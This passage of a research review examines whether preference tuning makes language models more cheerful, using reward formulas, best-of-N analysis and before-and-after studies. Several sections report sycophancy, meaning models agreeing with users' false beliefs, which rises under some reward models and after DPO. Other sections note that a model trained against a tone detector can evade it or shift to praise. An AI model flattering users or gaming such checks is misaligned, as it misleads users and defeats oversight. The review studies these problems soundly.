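The table repeats the calculation for smaller preferences. In each row the starting model is positive 20% of the time.

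| How often positive beats neutral | Reward gap | Share at pressure 1 | Share at pressure 5 | Share at pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (very positive answers, raw votes) | 0.56 | 31% | 81% | 99% |
| 59% (positive answers, raw votes) | 0.35 | 26% | 58% | 89% |
| 54.4% (Caoui's simplest estimate) | 0.18 | 23% | 38% | 59% |
| 51% (invented for comparison) | 0.04 | 21% | 23% | 27% |

If the starting model were positive half the time, tuning at pressure 1 would make it positive 64% of the time, as often as voters chose the positive answer. Lower pressure would move the model only part of the way to the voters' preference, and higher pressure would exaggerate that preference. At pressure 5, the model would be positive 94% of the time.

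The large figures in the top row are calculated from a raw win rate, on the assumption that the answers won because of their tone. Very positive answers may have won partly because better models wrote them, and a model in training can choose only among its own answers. If tone had no effect on votes and the model's cheerful answers were no better than its neutral ones, the reward gap would be zero and the share would stay at 20% at any pressure. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on how accurately the preference for positive answers is measured. Lowering that preference from 64% to 51% reduces the predicted share at pressure 5 from 81% to 23%, and the available estimates of human preference cover most of the range between 51% and 64%.

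A pressure value is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. If a developer rescales the rewards so that 0.56 becomes 0.28 but leaves the penalty at 0.2, the pressure on the original scale falls from 5 to 2.5. A reader who takes a penalty from a technical report therefore also needs the reward scale to find the right column of the table.

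Real training may also stop well before the ideal solution, and the reward model will have its own errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same reasoning to trace how a bias in raters' judgements would spread, and says that the size of the effect in actual RLHF systems has yet to be measured.

### Why the starting model's variety matters

Tuning that follows the formula can't create a positive answer that the starting model would never give, because a probability of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Brian Huang shows in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model* that tuning makes disfavoured answers rarer but never removes them completely, as long as rewards are finite.

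For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in how often it appears is proportional to share × (1 – share), where share is the fraction of the starting model's answers that have the trait. This product is highest at a share of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. With a reward gap of 0.56 and a very weak pressure of 0.1, a trait that starts at 50% gains about 1.4 percentage points, while one that starts at 1% gains less than 0.1 percentage points.

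Strong pressure can still make a rare trait much more common. At pressure 5, a trait that starts at 1% rises to about 14%. A common trait has less room to grow. If instruction tuning has already made a model positive in 95% of its answers, preference tuning can add at most five percentage points, however strongly people prefer cheerfulness.

The formula is based on comparing answers to the same prompt, so it predicts a change only if those answers vary in tone. If a model is always positive on a fifth of prompts and never positive on the rest, it is positive 20% of the time overall, but the formula predicts no change at any pressure. If the model is instead positive in 40% of its answers to half of the prompts and never positive on the other half, it reaches 46% overall at pressure 5, compared with 81% when it starts at 20% on every prompt. Chatbots probably match their tone to the prompt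 to some extent, so calculations from an overall average may predict too much change.

Real models are most likely to depart from this part of the theory. Shapira and colleagues treat the answers to each prompt as a separate distribution that training can adjust freely. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a model rewarded for cheerful replies to business plans might also become more cheerful when answering questions about tax forms.

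### When a few extreme answers decide the result

The calculation so far gives every positive answer the same advantage. In practice, people may like mild warmth but strongly dislike a gushing reply to bad news. Shapira and colleagues prove that rare strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences, so positive answers can win most votes but receive a lower average reward.

Suppose 90% of a model's positive answers are mildly warm and beat neutral answers 60% of the time. The other 10% gush and beat neutral answers 1% of the time. Together, the positive answers win about 54% of the votes. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the warm answers score 0.41 above neutral and the gushing ones score 4.60 below neutral, so the average positive answer scores about 0.1 below neutral.

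The average reward gap determines the direction of change only when pressure is weak. In this example, the share of positive answers falls very slightly at pressures below about 0.1. At pressure 1 it rises from 20% to 25%, because tuning has nearly eliminated the gushing answers and made the warm ones more common. Tuning can therefore make a model more positive even when the average reward gap is negative.

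Strong pressure can also reverse the increase in positive answers. Suppose all positive answers score 0.5, while 99% of neutral answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Positive answers have the higher average score. Their share rises from 20% to 26% at pressure 1, but falls almost to zero at pressure 5, because the model nearly always gives one of the neutral answers that score 3. The simple calculation remains exact if quality varies in the same way among positive and neutral answers. To predict the effect of strong tuning, researchers need to compare the whole spread of rewards in each group, especially the highest ones.

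Votes also may not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers, two that agree with the user and two that correct the user. The preferences include a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The average log-odds of the votes favour agreement, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are higher on average for correction. They show that this reversal can't happen if the voters' tilt is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

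### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also apply a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

Suppose N is 5. An answer that outscores 90% of the model's typical answers has a 66% chance of beating four others (0.9 multiplied by itself four times), while an answer of median quality has a 6% chance. The change in a trait again depends on a covariance:

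change in trait = N × covariance of the trait and (reward rank)^(N – 1)

An answer's reward rank is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. For best-of-N, this formula describes the procedure exactly and doesn't assume that training has reached an ideal solution.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the improvement in answers grew in the same way with the number of votes behind the reward model under best-of-N and under an approximation of ideal RLHF. But best-of-N can respond far more strongly to a tiny difference in scores, because it depends only on their order. If a positive tone adds 0.01 to the score of otherwise identical answers, RLHF at pressure 5 raises the share of positive answers from 20% to 21%. Best-of-16 raises it to 97%, because it returns a positive answer unless all 16 are neutral.

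Real answers also differ in other ways, and these differences usually outweigh such a small bonus. With two candidates, the selected answer is positive 36% of the time if positive answers always outscore neutral ones, but only about 21% of the time if positive answers outscore neutral ones in 52% of pairs. A small bonus therefore matters most on prompts where a model's answers are nearly equal in everything except tone.

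### Tests with agreeing and correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy, using prompts about trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise. In others the user challenged the chatbot's reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human votes.

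Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these models did not always prefer agreement. A few prompts were poor tests of sycophancy. One asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct.

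The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicted the effect of selection. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell where correction did.

This is the direction the theory predicts. The result shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can carry over to another's, though this isn't surprising, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The researchers also found more sycophancy in a publicly available model after RLHF than in its instruction-tuned starting point. That comparison is less direct evidence for the formula, because they used a finished model instead of tuning one themselves and varying the pressure.

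These tests all measured agreement, not tone. One set of instructions told the language model to support the user's stance, and the other told it to be accurate and correct mistakes. In the muscle example, the agreeing answer begins by saying the user is "basically right" and the correcting one begins with "Actually". Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or how strongly positive the answers sounded, and that the reward models might have preferred an encouraging style. Part of the measured advantage for agreement could therefore come from a preference for positive tone, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

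Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Testing the claim with any of these methods would require scoring answers for positive tone throughout training while holding their substance constant.

### Subtracting the bias from the reward

The formula also suggests a remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for a model that is no more sycophantic than the starting model but otherwise as close as possible to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that there is exactly one such model for each prompt, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer when the user's belief is false:

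penalty = (1 / pressure) × log(average e^(pressure × reward) of agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

If this comes out negative, tuning would not have increased sycophancy and the penalty is zero.

To apply this to tone, we can replace agreeing answers with positive ones and correcting answers with neutral ones. In the simple case, the penalty equals the reward gap, so subtracting 0.56 from the reward of every positive answer would keep 20% of the model's answers positive at any pressure. When positive answers vary in reward, the penalty depends on the pressure. In the example with warm and gushing answers, it is about 0.30 at pressure 1 and 0.38 at pressure 5. A penalty is needed there even though positive answers have a lower average reward than neutral ones.

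Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation in practice, and the penalties might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that stops sycophancy from rising on average, though it could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They haven't tested either kind of penalty in training. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

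Any such penalty requires a reliable detector of the trait. The detector could be a language model acting as a judge, a small classifier, or a probe that measures the trait from a model's internal activity. Its errors become more serious once a model is trained against it, because answers it misses escape the penalty and become more common. For example, if the detector identified cheerfulness by exclamation marks, the model would soon learn to write effusively without them.

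Developers would also have to decide which prompts the penalty should cover, since a positive tone is sometimes appropriate, as when congratulating somebody on a new baby. Agreement with a false belief, by contrast, is always a fault. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one biased feature can shift the pressure onto a correlated one. For instance, a model penalized for a cheerful tone might offer more praise or agreement in a neutral voice. The penalty also only prevents an increase, so a starting model that is already more positive than people would stay that way.

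## Comparing the same model before and after tuning

The most direct test of whether tuning makes a model more positive is to give it the same task before and after tuning. Both versions learned from the same text, so a difference between them must come from the training in between. If researchers compare two companies' chatbots instead, they can't separate the effect of tuning from differences in text, size or design.

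### What can spoil the comparison

A base model only continues text, so researchers often have to prompt it differently from the tuned version. To get a score for the meal-kit plan, they might give the base model "Out of ten, this plan deserves" to finish, and ask the tuned version for a score directly. If the two scores differed, the wording of the prompts could be the reason.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's judgments far more than tuning does. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen3.5 model as judges of research proposals. With a standard prompt, the base model recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and the tuned model 19.2%, so they were almost equally lenient. An "aggressive" prompt raised these figures to 98.7% and 89.3%, but both versions then also rejected most of the sound proposals. Giving one version the standard prompt and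 the other the aggressive prompt would therefore have made tuning seem to have a large effect, when most of the difference came from the prompt.

Comparing a finished assistant with its base model also measures the combined effect of instruction tuning, preference tuning and any character training. If preference tuning made the model more cheerful and character training made it more reserved, the two effects could cancel out.

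### How good a win feels

Marks and Vollberg tested nine tuned models and one base model on a gambling task. The prompt explained that the model would pick one of two shapes, with an even chance of winning (or losing) a stated sum, and asked how that outcome would feel. Every outcome had its own prompt, and each tuned model went through the task 30 times. The researchers then fitted curves to the ratings, separately for gains and losses:

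strength of feeling = scale × amount^curvature

The scale, which is the strength of feeling about an outcome of £1, was larger for gains than for losses in eight of the nine tuned models, by between 1.2 and 24.3 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap. It rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50, the highest possible rating, and losses of the same size at about –26. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly than gains below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. People who did this task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

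The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also favoured gains, with an average scale of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. Its fitted ratings were +41 for winning £5 and –32 for losing £5. The gap remained when Marks and Vollberg removed suspect answers, including 191 in which the model only repeated the sum of money. Preference tuning can't explain this skew, because the base model had not been tuned. The result fits the researchers' suggestion that models may pick up a positive skew from human writing.

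This is good evidence that the skew can exist without tuning, but it doesn't show how much tuning adds, because Marks and Vollberg didn't test a tuned version of the 405B model. The closest model they tested was Llama 3.1 70B, the one exception among the tuned models. That could mean tuning reduced the skew in this family, but the two models differ in size and were given different prompts.

The base model's ratings are also older, from February 2026, because its provider withdrew it before the main experiment. The prompts used then lacked spaces between some sentences and didn't explicitly state the 50% chance. These flaws probably didn't create the skew, since nine of the ten sets of ratings collected with the old prompts showed it. Still, one base model is weak evidence about others, and gains had the larger scale in only 62% of its runs.

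The skew towards gains mostly faded when models could compare outcomes. Marks and Vollberg had two tuned models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the wins and losses in one list. The gap disappeared for GPT-5 nano. For Kimi K2.5, it went from 3.1 points in favour of gains to 1.4 points in favour of losses. When the prompt instead included the model's own earlier ratings, GPT-5 nano rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss, but rated losses more strongly above about £10. In a version of the task about share prices, either kind of comparison removed the gap. The gap was also largely absent when models chose between gambles and sure sums.

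A stable tendency to value gains more should have persisted through these changes. Part of the skew may instead come from how models use a rating scale when they have nothing to compare an outcome with, since they often gave even small wins nearly the highest rating. The models also rated how they themselves would feel, so the ratings don't show what the models would tell a user who had won or lost money.

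### Gloomier emotions in Claude

Researchers can avoid ratings by looking at a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "gloomy" or "playful". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each emotion.

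They then gave the same prompts to the base model and the finished model. Some prompts were neutral questions and others were emotionally difficult, such as a user saying that Claude has replaced their friends. They measured each model's activity at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and calculated its cosine similarity with each emotion's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

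Post-training raised the values for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad". It lowered them for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic", but also for "spiteful" and "obstinate". Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a move toward less pleasant (lower-valence) and less excited (lower-arousal) emotions. If preference tuning generally makes models more positive, we would expect valence to rise.

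The changes on neutral questions had a correlation of 0.90 with the changes on difficult prompts, so post-training seems to have shifted the model's emotions in much the same way whatever the prompt, rather than only making it sadder about sad subjects. The values before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on difficult prompts, so the overall pattern was still recognisable.

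The model's replies also changed after training. When a user called Claude "basically perfect", the base model said it was flattered, while the finished model said the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The researchers suggest that training may have pushed Claude away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

This evidence covers everything Anthropic did after pretraining, so it doesn't show the effect of preference tuning alone. The measurements are also of internal activity rather than the tone of the text. Steering experiments show that these directions influence what Claude writes, but a higher value for "gloomy" before a reply to a lonely user may lead Claude to express concern rather than write a gloomy answer.

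Another problem with comparisons of this kind is that recent base models may have picked up a chatbot's manner from their training text before tuning. When asked how it felt about being shut down, the base model in one reply called itself "an AI assistant created by Anthropic", so it had evidently learned something about how Claude talks. Similar learning could also have affected the ratings from Llama 3.1 405B.

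### Narrowing of tone

Enthusiasm and spite both weakened in Claude, which suggests that its tone may have narrowed as well as shifted. When tone narrows, strongly positive and strongly negative language both become rarer. This can look like growing positivity or negativity, depending on what researchers measure.

Suppose a model writes four summaries, and a classifier scores their sentiment from –1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The table shows how different kinds of tuning would change the scores. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

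| Effect of tuning | Scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –0.8, –0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Raises every score by 0.2 | –0.6, 0, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Halves every score | –0.4, –0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Halves only the negative scores | –0.4, –0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Halves only the positive scores | –0.8, –0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | –0.13 | 0.20 |

An upward shift in scores raises the average, while narrowing lowers the variance, and either can happen without the other. A fall in variance therefore doesn't show which way the average moved. For example, halving only the negative scores and halving only the positive ones both lower the variance by 42%, but the first raises the average and the second lowers it. If the original texts lean positive, as everyday language does, moving every score toward neutral would make the average less positive.

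In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news stories, first by imitation and then with RLHF. They scored the summaries with sentiment classifiers and report that RLHF reduced the variance of the scores by 30–40%. Three people also judged 50 pairs of summaries and found the RLHF versions more neutral, rating them 2.1 on average, compared with 3.4 for the versions from before RLHF. The paper doesn't give the average sentiment, so it is evidence that RLHF narrowed the spread of sentiment, but not that it made the summaries more positive or more negative.

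The detailed figures don't match the headline. The RLHF results in the table below come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

| Training | Penalty (β) | Variance | Fall from before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
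| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

The variance fell most where the penalty was heaviest. This is surprising, because a heavier penalty should hold the tuned model closer to its starting point and so keep its variance closer to 0.210. Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the penalty suppresses emotional words because these are rare, but the starting model already used those words, so a heavy penalty should protect them.

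An earlier paper by the same team, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), adds to the doubt. It uses the same base models, datasets and PPO penalties, but sentiment variance falls by only 24% from the lightest penalty to the heaviest (0.58, 0.51 and 0.44), compared with 60% in the later paper. A different sentiment scale wouldn't explain the gap, since it wouldn't change the percentages. The earlier paper defines variance as the spread within a text and the later one as the spread across summaries, which may explain some of the gap. Until someone else repeats the experiment, the human ratings are probably the best evidence here that the summaries became flatter, though they cover only 50 pairs.

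### Opposite changes in different model families

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) got around the problem of prompting base models by giving the base and tuned versions the start of an answer to continue. They took 20 answers in which the tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 27B had become frustrated after users repeatedly rejected its work. They cut some off near the beginning, while the tone was still neutral, and others where emotional language first appeared, then paraphrased these openings so that Gemma's style wouldn't influence the result. Base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued the openings, and an AI judge scored the frustration in each continuation from 0 to 10.

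The three base models behaved similarly, but tuning increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was neutral, 6% of the tuned Gemma's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo. Tuning can therefore make a model sound more negative, at least under pressure. The results for Qwen and OLMo don't show that tuning can make a model sound more positive, because a model can become less frustrated without becoming more cheerful.

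Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* (2026) found a similar split in models' probability estimates. They asked base and tuned versions of eleven models for the percent chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. They added the two answers, subtracted 100, and treated a positive result as optimism. Tuning lowered this score by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models and raised it by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models.

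The score is a poor measure of optimism, however, because a model that gives both success and failure a 60% chance gets +20, even though it rates them equally likely. The largest rise in the Llama family was in Llama 3.2 1B, from –33.7 to +7.3. Its two estimates should add up to 100%, and they went from about 66% before tuning to 107% afterwards, so its answers became more consistent. Some base models also often failed to give usable answers. The opposite changes in Qwen and Llama are still hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning shifts every model in the same direction.

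Soligo and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of preference tuning. They collected 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, each with one calm answer and one frustrated one, and used DPO to train the finished Gemma model to prefer the calm answers. The share of answers with high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%, and frustration also fell on other kinds of question and in longer conversations.

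The model and the test prompts stayed the same, so we can be confident that DPO caused the change. A few hundred consistent preferences can evidently change a model's tone. But the researchers chose the preference pairs to make Gemma calmer. To learn whether ordinary preference data make models more positive, we need to look at models trained on data that nobody selected for tone.

### Following open models one stage at a time

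For its open models OLMo and Tulu, the Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. The base model usually goes through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing the checkpoints just before and just after DPO isolates the effect of preference tuning, and both can answer the same prompts. No study seems to have reported the average tone of a model's answers at each stage, but several have measured something related.

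The closest study is Berg and Kaiser (2026), *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had the finished OLMo 2 32B describe visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". While it described one of them, they made the description more or less pleasant by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, derived from passages about good and bad feelings. Then, without adding the pattern, they showed both descriptions to the checkpoint from every training stage and asked which zone it would continue in.

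The base model had little preference for the more pleasantly described zone. The preference grew after instruction tuning, rose sharply during DPO and then changed little. The same pattern appeared when Berg and Kaiser kept the text identical and altered only the internal activity the model had stored while reading it. The direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant passages was nearly the same in every checkpoint, so they conclude that DPO taught the model to act on a distinction it had already learned.

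This is the best evidence here that preference tuning strengthens a model's response to valence. But it is evidence about the model's choices, and a model that prefers pleasant places won't necessarily write cheerful answers. Base models may also be worse at making any choice when asked, which would make all their preferences look weak. Testing the same checkpoints on a choice unrelated to pleasantness, such as between a large place and a small one, would help rule this out.

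Agreement with users, as distinct from tone, also tends to rise at the DPO stage. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about personal decisions such as naming a cat. OLMo 3.1 32B was more likely to approve of a name when the user had already settled on it than when the user asked neutrally. DPO increased this difference from 19 to 42 percentage points. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophantic agreement more than doubled in OLMo 3 7B after DPO.

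OLMo's preference data are another reason for caution. For 125,000 of the pairs used to train OLMo 3, developers counted an answer from a large Qwen model as preferred and one from a much smaller Qwen model as rejected. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. If OLMo 3 became more positive during DPO, that would be evidence about preference tuning but not about what people prefer. The source of the pairs can also affect the outcome. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the large-versus-small pairs alone.

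Data from *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) might already be enough to test part of the claim. Six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 72 people in the United States answered the same 17 questions about emotional situations, including one about how pleasant or unpleasant each situation was. The paper found that tuning barely changed how sharply the model's ratings separated one emotion from another, although it made the model more decisive about which number to give. Comparing the average pleasantness ratings instead would show whether each stage made the model rate situations more favourably, and whether its ratings moved closer to people's or further away.

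Testing whether tone differences in the preference data make models more cheerful would require new training runs. Researchers could take one instruction-tuned checkpoint and tune two copies of it on equal numbers of human votes, one on ordinary pairs and the other only on pairs in which both answers had the same tone. Judges would then compare answers from the original checkpoint and both copies to the same prompts, recording the average tone and the shares of strongly positive and strongly negative answers. If only the copy trained on ordinary pairs became more cheerful, differences in tone between the preferred and rejected answers would be the likely cause. If both copies became equally cheerful, a better explanation would be that cheerfulness rose only because it came along with quality.

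## Comparing tuned models with people on the same task

Marks and Vollberg could compare models with people because people had already done the gambling task in an earlier study. Many comparisons lack human results on the same task. Pyreddy and Zaman (2025), in *EmoXpt*, collected people's tweets about ChatGPT and similar tools, had ChatGPT respond to some of them, and found its responses consistently more positive than the tweets. But the people were giving their opinions, some of them critical, while ChatGPT was replying to a stranger. People replying to the same tweets might also have sounded more positive than the tweets did.

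### Answering surveys in place of real people

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who had answered large surveys in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. The questions came from the American National Election Studies, the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey, and an international study of how people make risky decisions. The researchers gave a model each sampled respondent's social and economic profile and asked it to answer as that person would.

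The models answered slightly different questions from the people, because a language model had rewritten every question to stand alone. In one survey, people rated the importance of friends as one item in a list of aspects of life, while the models were asked only "How important are friends in your life?" People rating the whole list may compare friends with the other items, which would change their ratings.

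The researchers kept 406 questions and sorted them into six categories. They ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent, meaning kind, safe or socially approved, and compared the average position of the answers:

benevolence gap = (models' average position – people's average position) / number of options

Multiplying the gap by the number of options gives the difference in steps along the answer scale. The paper's text refers to 18 models, but its results list 23, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table below averages all 23.

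| Category | Average gap | Steps on a four-option question | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | 0.068 | 0.27 | 22 of 23 |
| Social desirability (presenting oneself well) | 0.062 | 0.25 | 23 of 23 |
| Fairness optimism | 0.012 | 0.05 | 17 of 23 |
| Prosociality (wanting to help others) | 0.011 | 0.04 | 17 of 23 |
| Benevolent interpretation | 0.005 | 0.02 | 14 of 23 |
| Emotional softening | 0.004 | 0.01 | 10 of 23 |

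A gap of 0.25 steps is equivalent to one person in four choosing the next most benevolent option. This difference is modest but very consistent for the top two categories, neither of which is quite the same as positivity. A harm-averse answer can be gloomy, for example if it opposes a new technology because something might go wrong. The categories closest to a rosy view of the world are fairness optimism and benevolent interpretation, where the models differ from people by 0.05 steps or less. The study is good evidence that tuned models give safer and more respectable survey answers than people do, but weak evidence that they give more positive ones.

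Some of the gap seems to come from tuning. In the Qwen2.5 family, the tuned version was more benevolent than its base model at four of the five sizes tested. Li and colleagues can't tell which stage of tuning was responsible. In the Qwen3 family, the gap grew with size, from almost nothing in the smallest model. Small models may also make more random errors, which could cancel out and bring their average close to people's by accident. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the gap in all three models tested this way.

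#### Three ways of asking, and two languages

The gap was largest when the researchers asked the model to answer as itself, smaller when they asked it to play the respondent, and smallest when they asked it to predict which option the respondent would choose. The models were more benevolent than people in all three cases. If a model predicts people's answers more accurately than it reproduces them in role-play, ignorance of what people think can't explain the whole role-play gap.

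Li and colleagues also translated the questions into Chinese and retested three models. No category moved from one side of the human average to the other. Qwen3-32B became more harm-averse and less optimistic about fairness in Chinese, while GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed. This tests whether the language of the prompt matters, but comparing the models with Chinese speakers would require answers from people who took the surveys in Chinese.

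#### Playing unpleasant people

In another test, the researchers rewrote the profiles so that every respondent was antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. Such people should give less benevolent answers than the average person. The models' answers became less benevolent on fairness optimism, emotional softening and benevolent interpretation, but they never fell below the human average on social desirability, prosociality or harm aversion.

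Li and colleagues conclude that tuned models have lost some of their ability to imitate the less benevolent part of the population. This is plausible for prosociality and harm aversion. But the social desirability result has another possible explanation, because a selfish person may well lie on a survey to look good. The test also covered only tuned models. It would be much better evidence that tuning had removed the ability if base models given the same profiles fell below the human average.

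#### Removing the gap

The proposed correction uses each model's answers without a profile as an estimate of its own leanings, then divides part of them out:

corrected probability ∝ probability with the profile / (probability without it)^α

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a question has two options, and a model chooses the kinder one 80% of the time when playing a certain person and 90% of the time without a profile. An α of 0.5 lowers the 80% to 57%, and an α of 1 lowers it to 31%.

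With α at about 0.5, the gaps for Qwen3-32B came close to zero in all six categories. With α at 1, several categories fell below the human average. The method needs no retraining, only access to the model's probabilities. But the researchers judged each value of α by the same human answers they were trying to match, so a fairer test would fix α in advance and use new questions. Among simpler remedies, asking a model whether its answer reflected the person or its own preference reduced the gap without closing it, and changing how randomly the model sampled its answers made almost no difference.

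### Rewriting what people wrote

Studies in which models rewrite human texts can show whether models write more cheerfully than people. They compare each rewrite with the original, which has the same topic and intended reader. Survey answers can't show this because they are choices between fixed options.

In a study described in Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment*, researchers had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets and scored both versions with VADER, a sentiment tool based on a list of rated words. Positive and negative tweets both moved towards neutral, and the negative ones moved further. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, the tweets were about climate change, and the researchers found a similar effect in Amazon product reviews. The effect persisted even when they told the models to preserve the original sentiment.

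One of the researchers, Ashkan Eshghi, describes the result as an "overall shift towards positivity". But a narrower range of tone can also raise the average. If rewriting halved every negative score and cut every positive one by a quarter, on a scale from –1 to 1, the average would rise for some mixes of tweets and fall for others.

| Tweets | Scores before | Scores after | Average before | Average after |
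|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half negative | –0.8, –0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | –0.4, –0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Mostly positive | –0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | –0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.325 |

The average rises in the first row because the negative tweets lose more intensity, and falls in the second because there are more positive tweets to tone down. The same rewriter would therefore seem to make text more positive to a researcher who studied complaints, and more negative to one who studied thank-you notes. Reporting the change separately for positive and negative texts avoids this problem.

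Any rewriter would probably move the scores somewhat towards neutral. A tweet may get an extreme score because of one or two words, and a paraphrase that replaces them will usually score closer to the middle. Having people paraphrase the same tweets would show how much of the flattening is specific to language models.

Expert classifications, as well as word lists, provide evidence that models soften harsh language more than mild language. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts classified sentences before and after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences and 37.9% of the derogatory ones stayed in the same category, compared with 87.1% of the formal or polite ones. More than half of the taboo sentences became informal. These shifts show a change in politeness, but a sentence can lose a swear word and remain just as negative about its subject.

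#### Improving an argument

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve student essays and short arguments rather than paraphrase them. In the model they studied most closely, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, average sentiment fell from 0.132 in the originals to 0.114 in the rewrites, on a scale from –1 to 1. Nearly half of the texts became clearly less positive, and just over a quarter became clearly more positive. Huber and Niklaus found no positivity bias and describe the change as a shift towards neutral.

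Their average change in sentiment was +629%, but the median change was –15%. The gap arises because they divided each change by the original score, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 counts as 1,000%, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as only 20%.

The German arguments became much more positive, unlike all the English ones. This is weak evidence about how models write in German, because the researchers used a different kind of sentiment score for German and the German texts were all very short, though the difference between languages might be real.

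Two reviewers also did a blind comparison of originals and rewrites, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. People can evidently prefer a model's version even when the model makes such texts slightly less positive on average.

#### When people revise the same draft

In the best-matched comparison, a person and a model revise the same draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the same drafts and comments.

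The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models used 37–54% more positive words than the first drafts, but also 24–38% more negative ones. This increase in both kinds of words is the opposite of the flattening in the tweets.

Suppose a draft has six positive and three negative words in every hundred. If positive words increased by 45% and negative words by 31%, both near the middle of those ranges, there would be 8.7 positive words and 3.9 negative ones. The essay would be noticeably more emotional, but the positive share of its emotional words would rise only from 67% to 69%.

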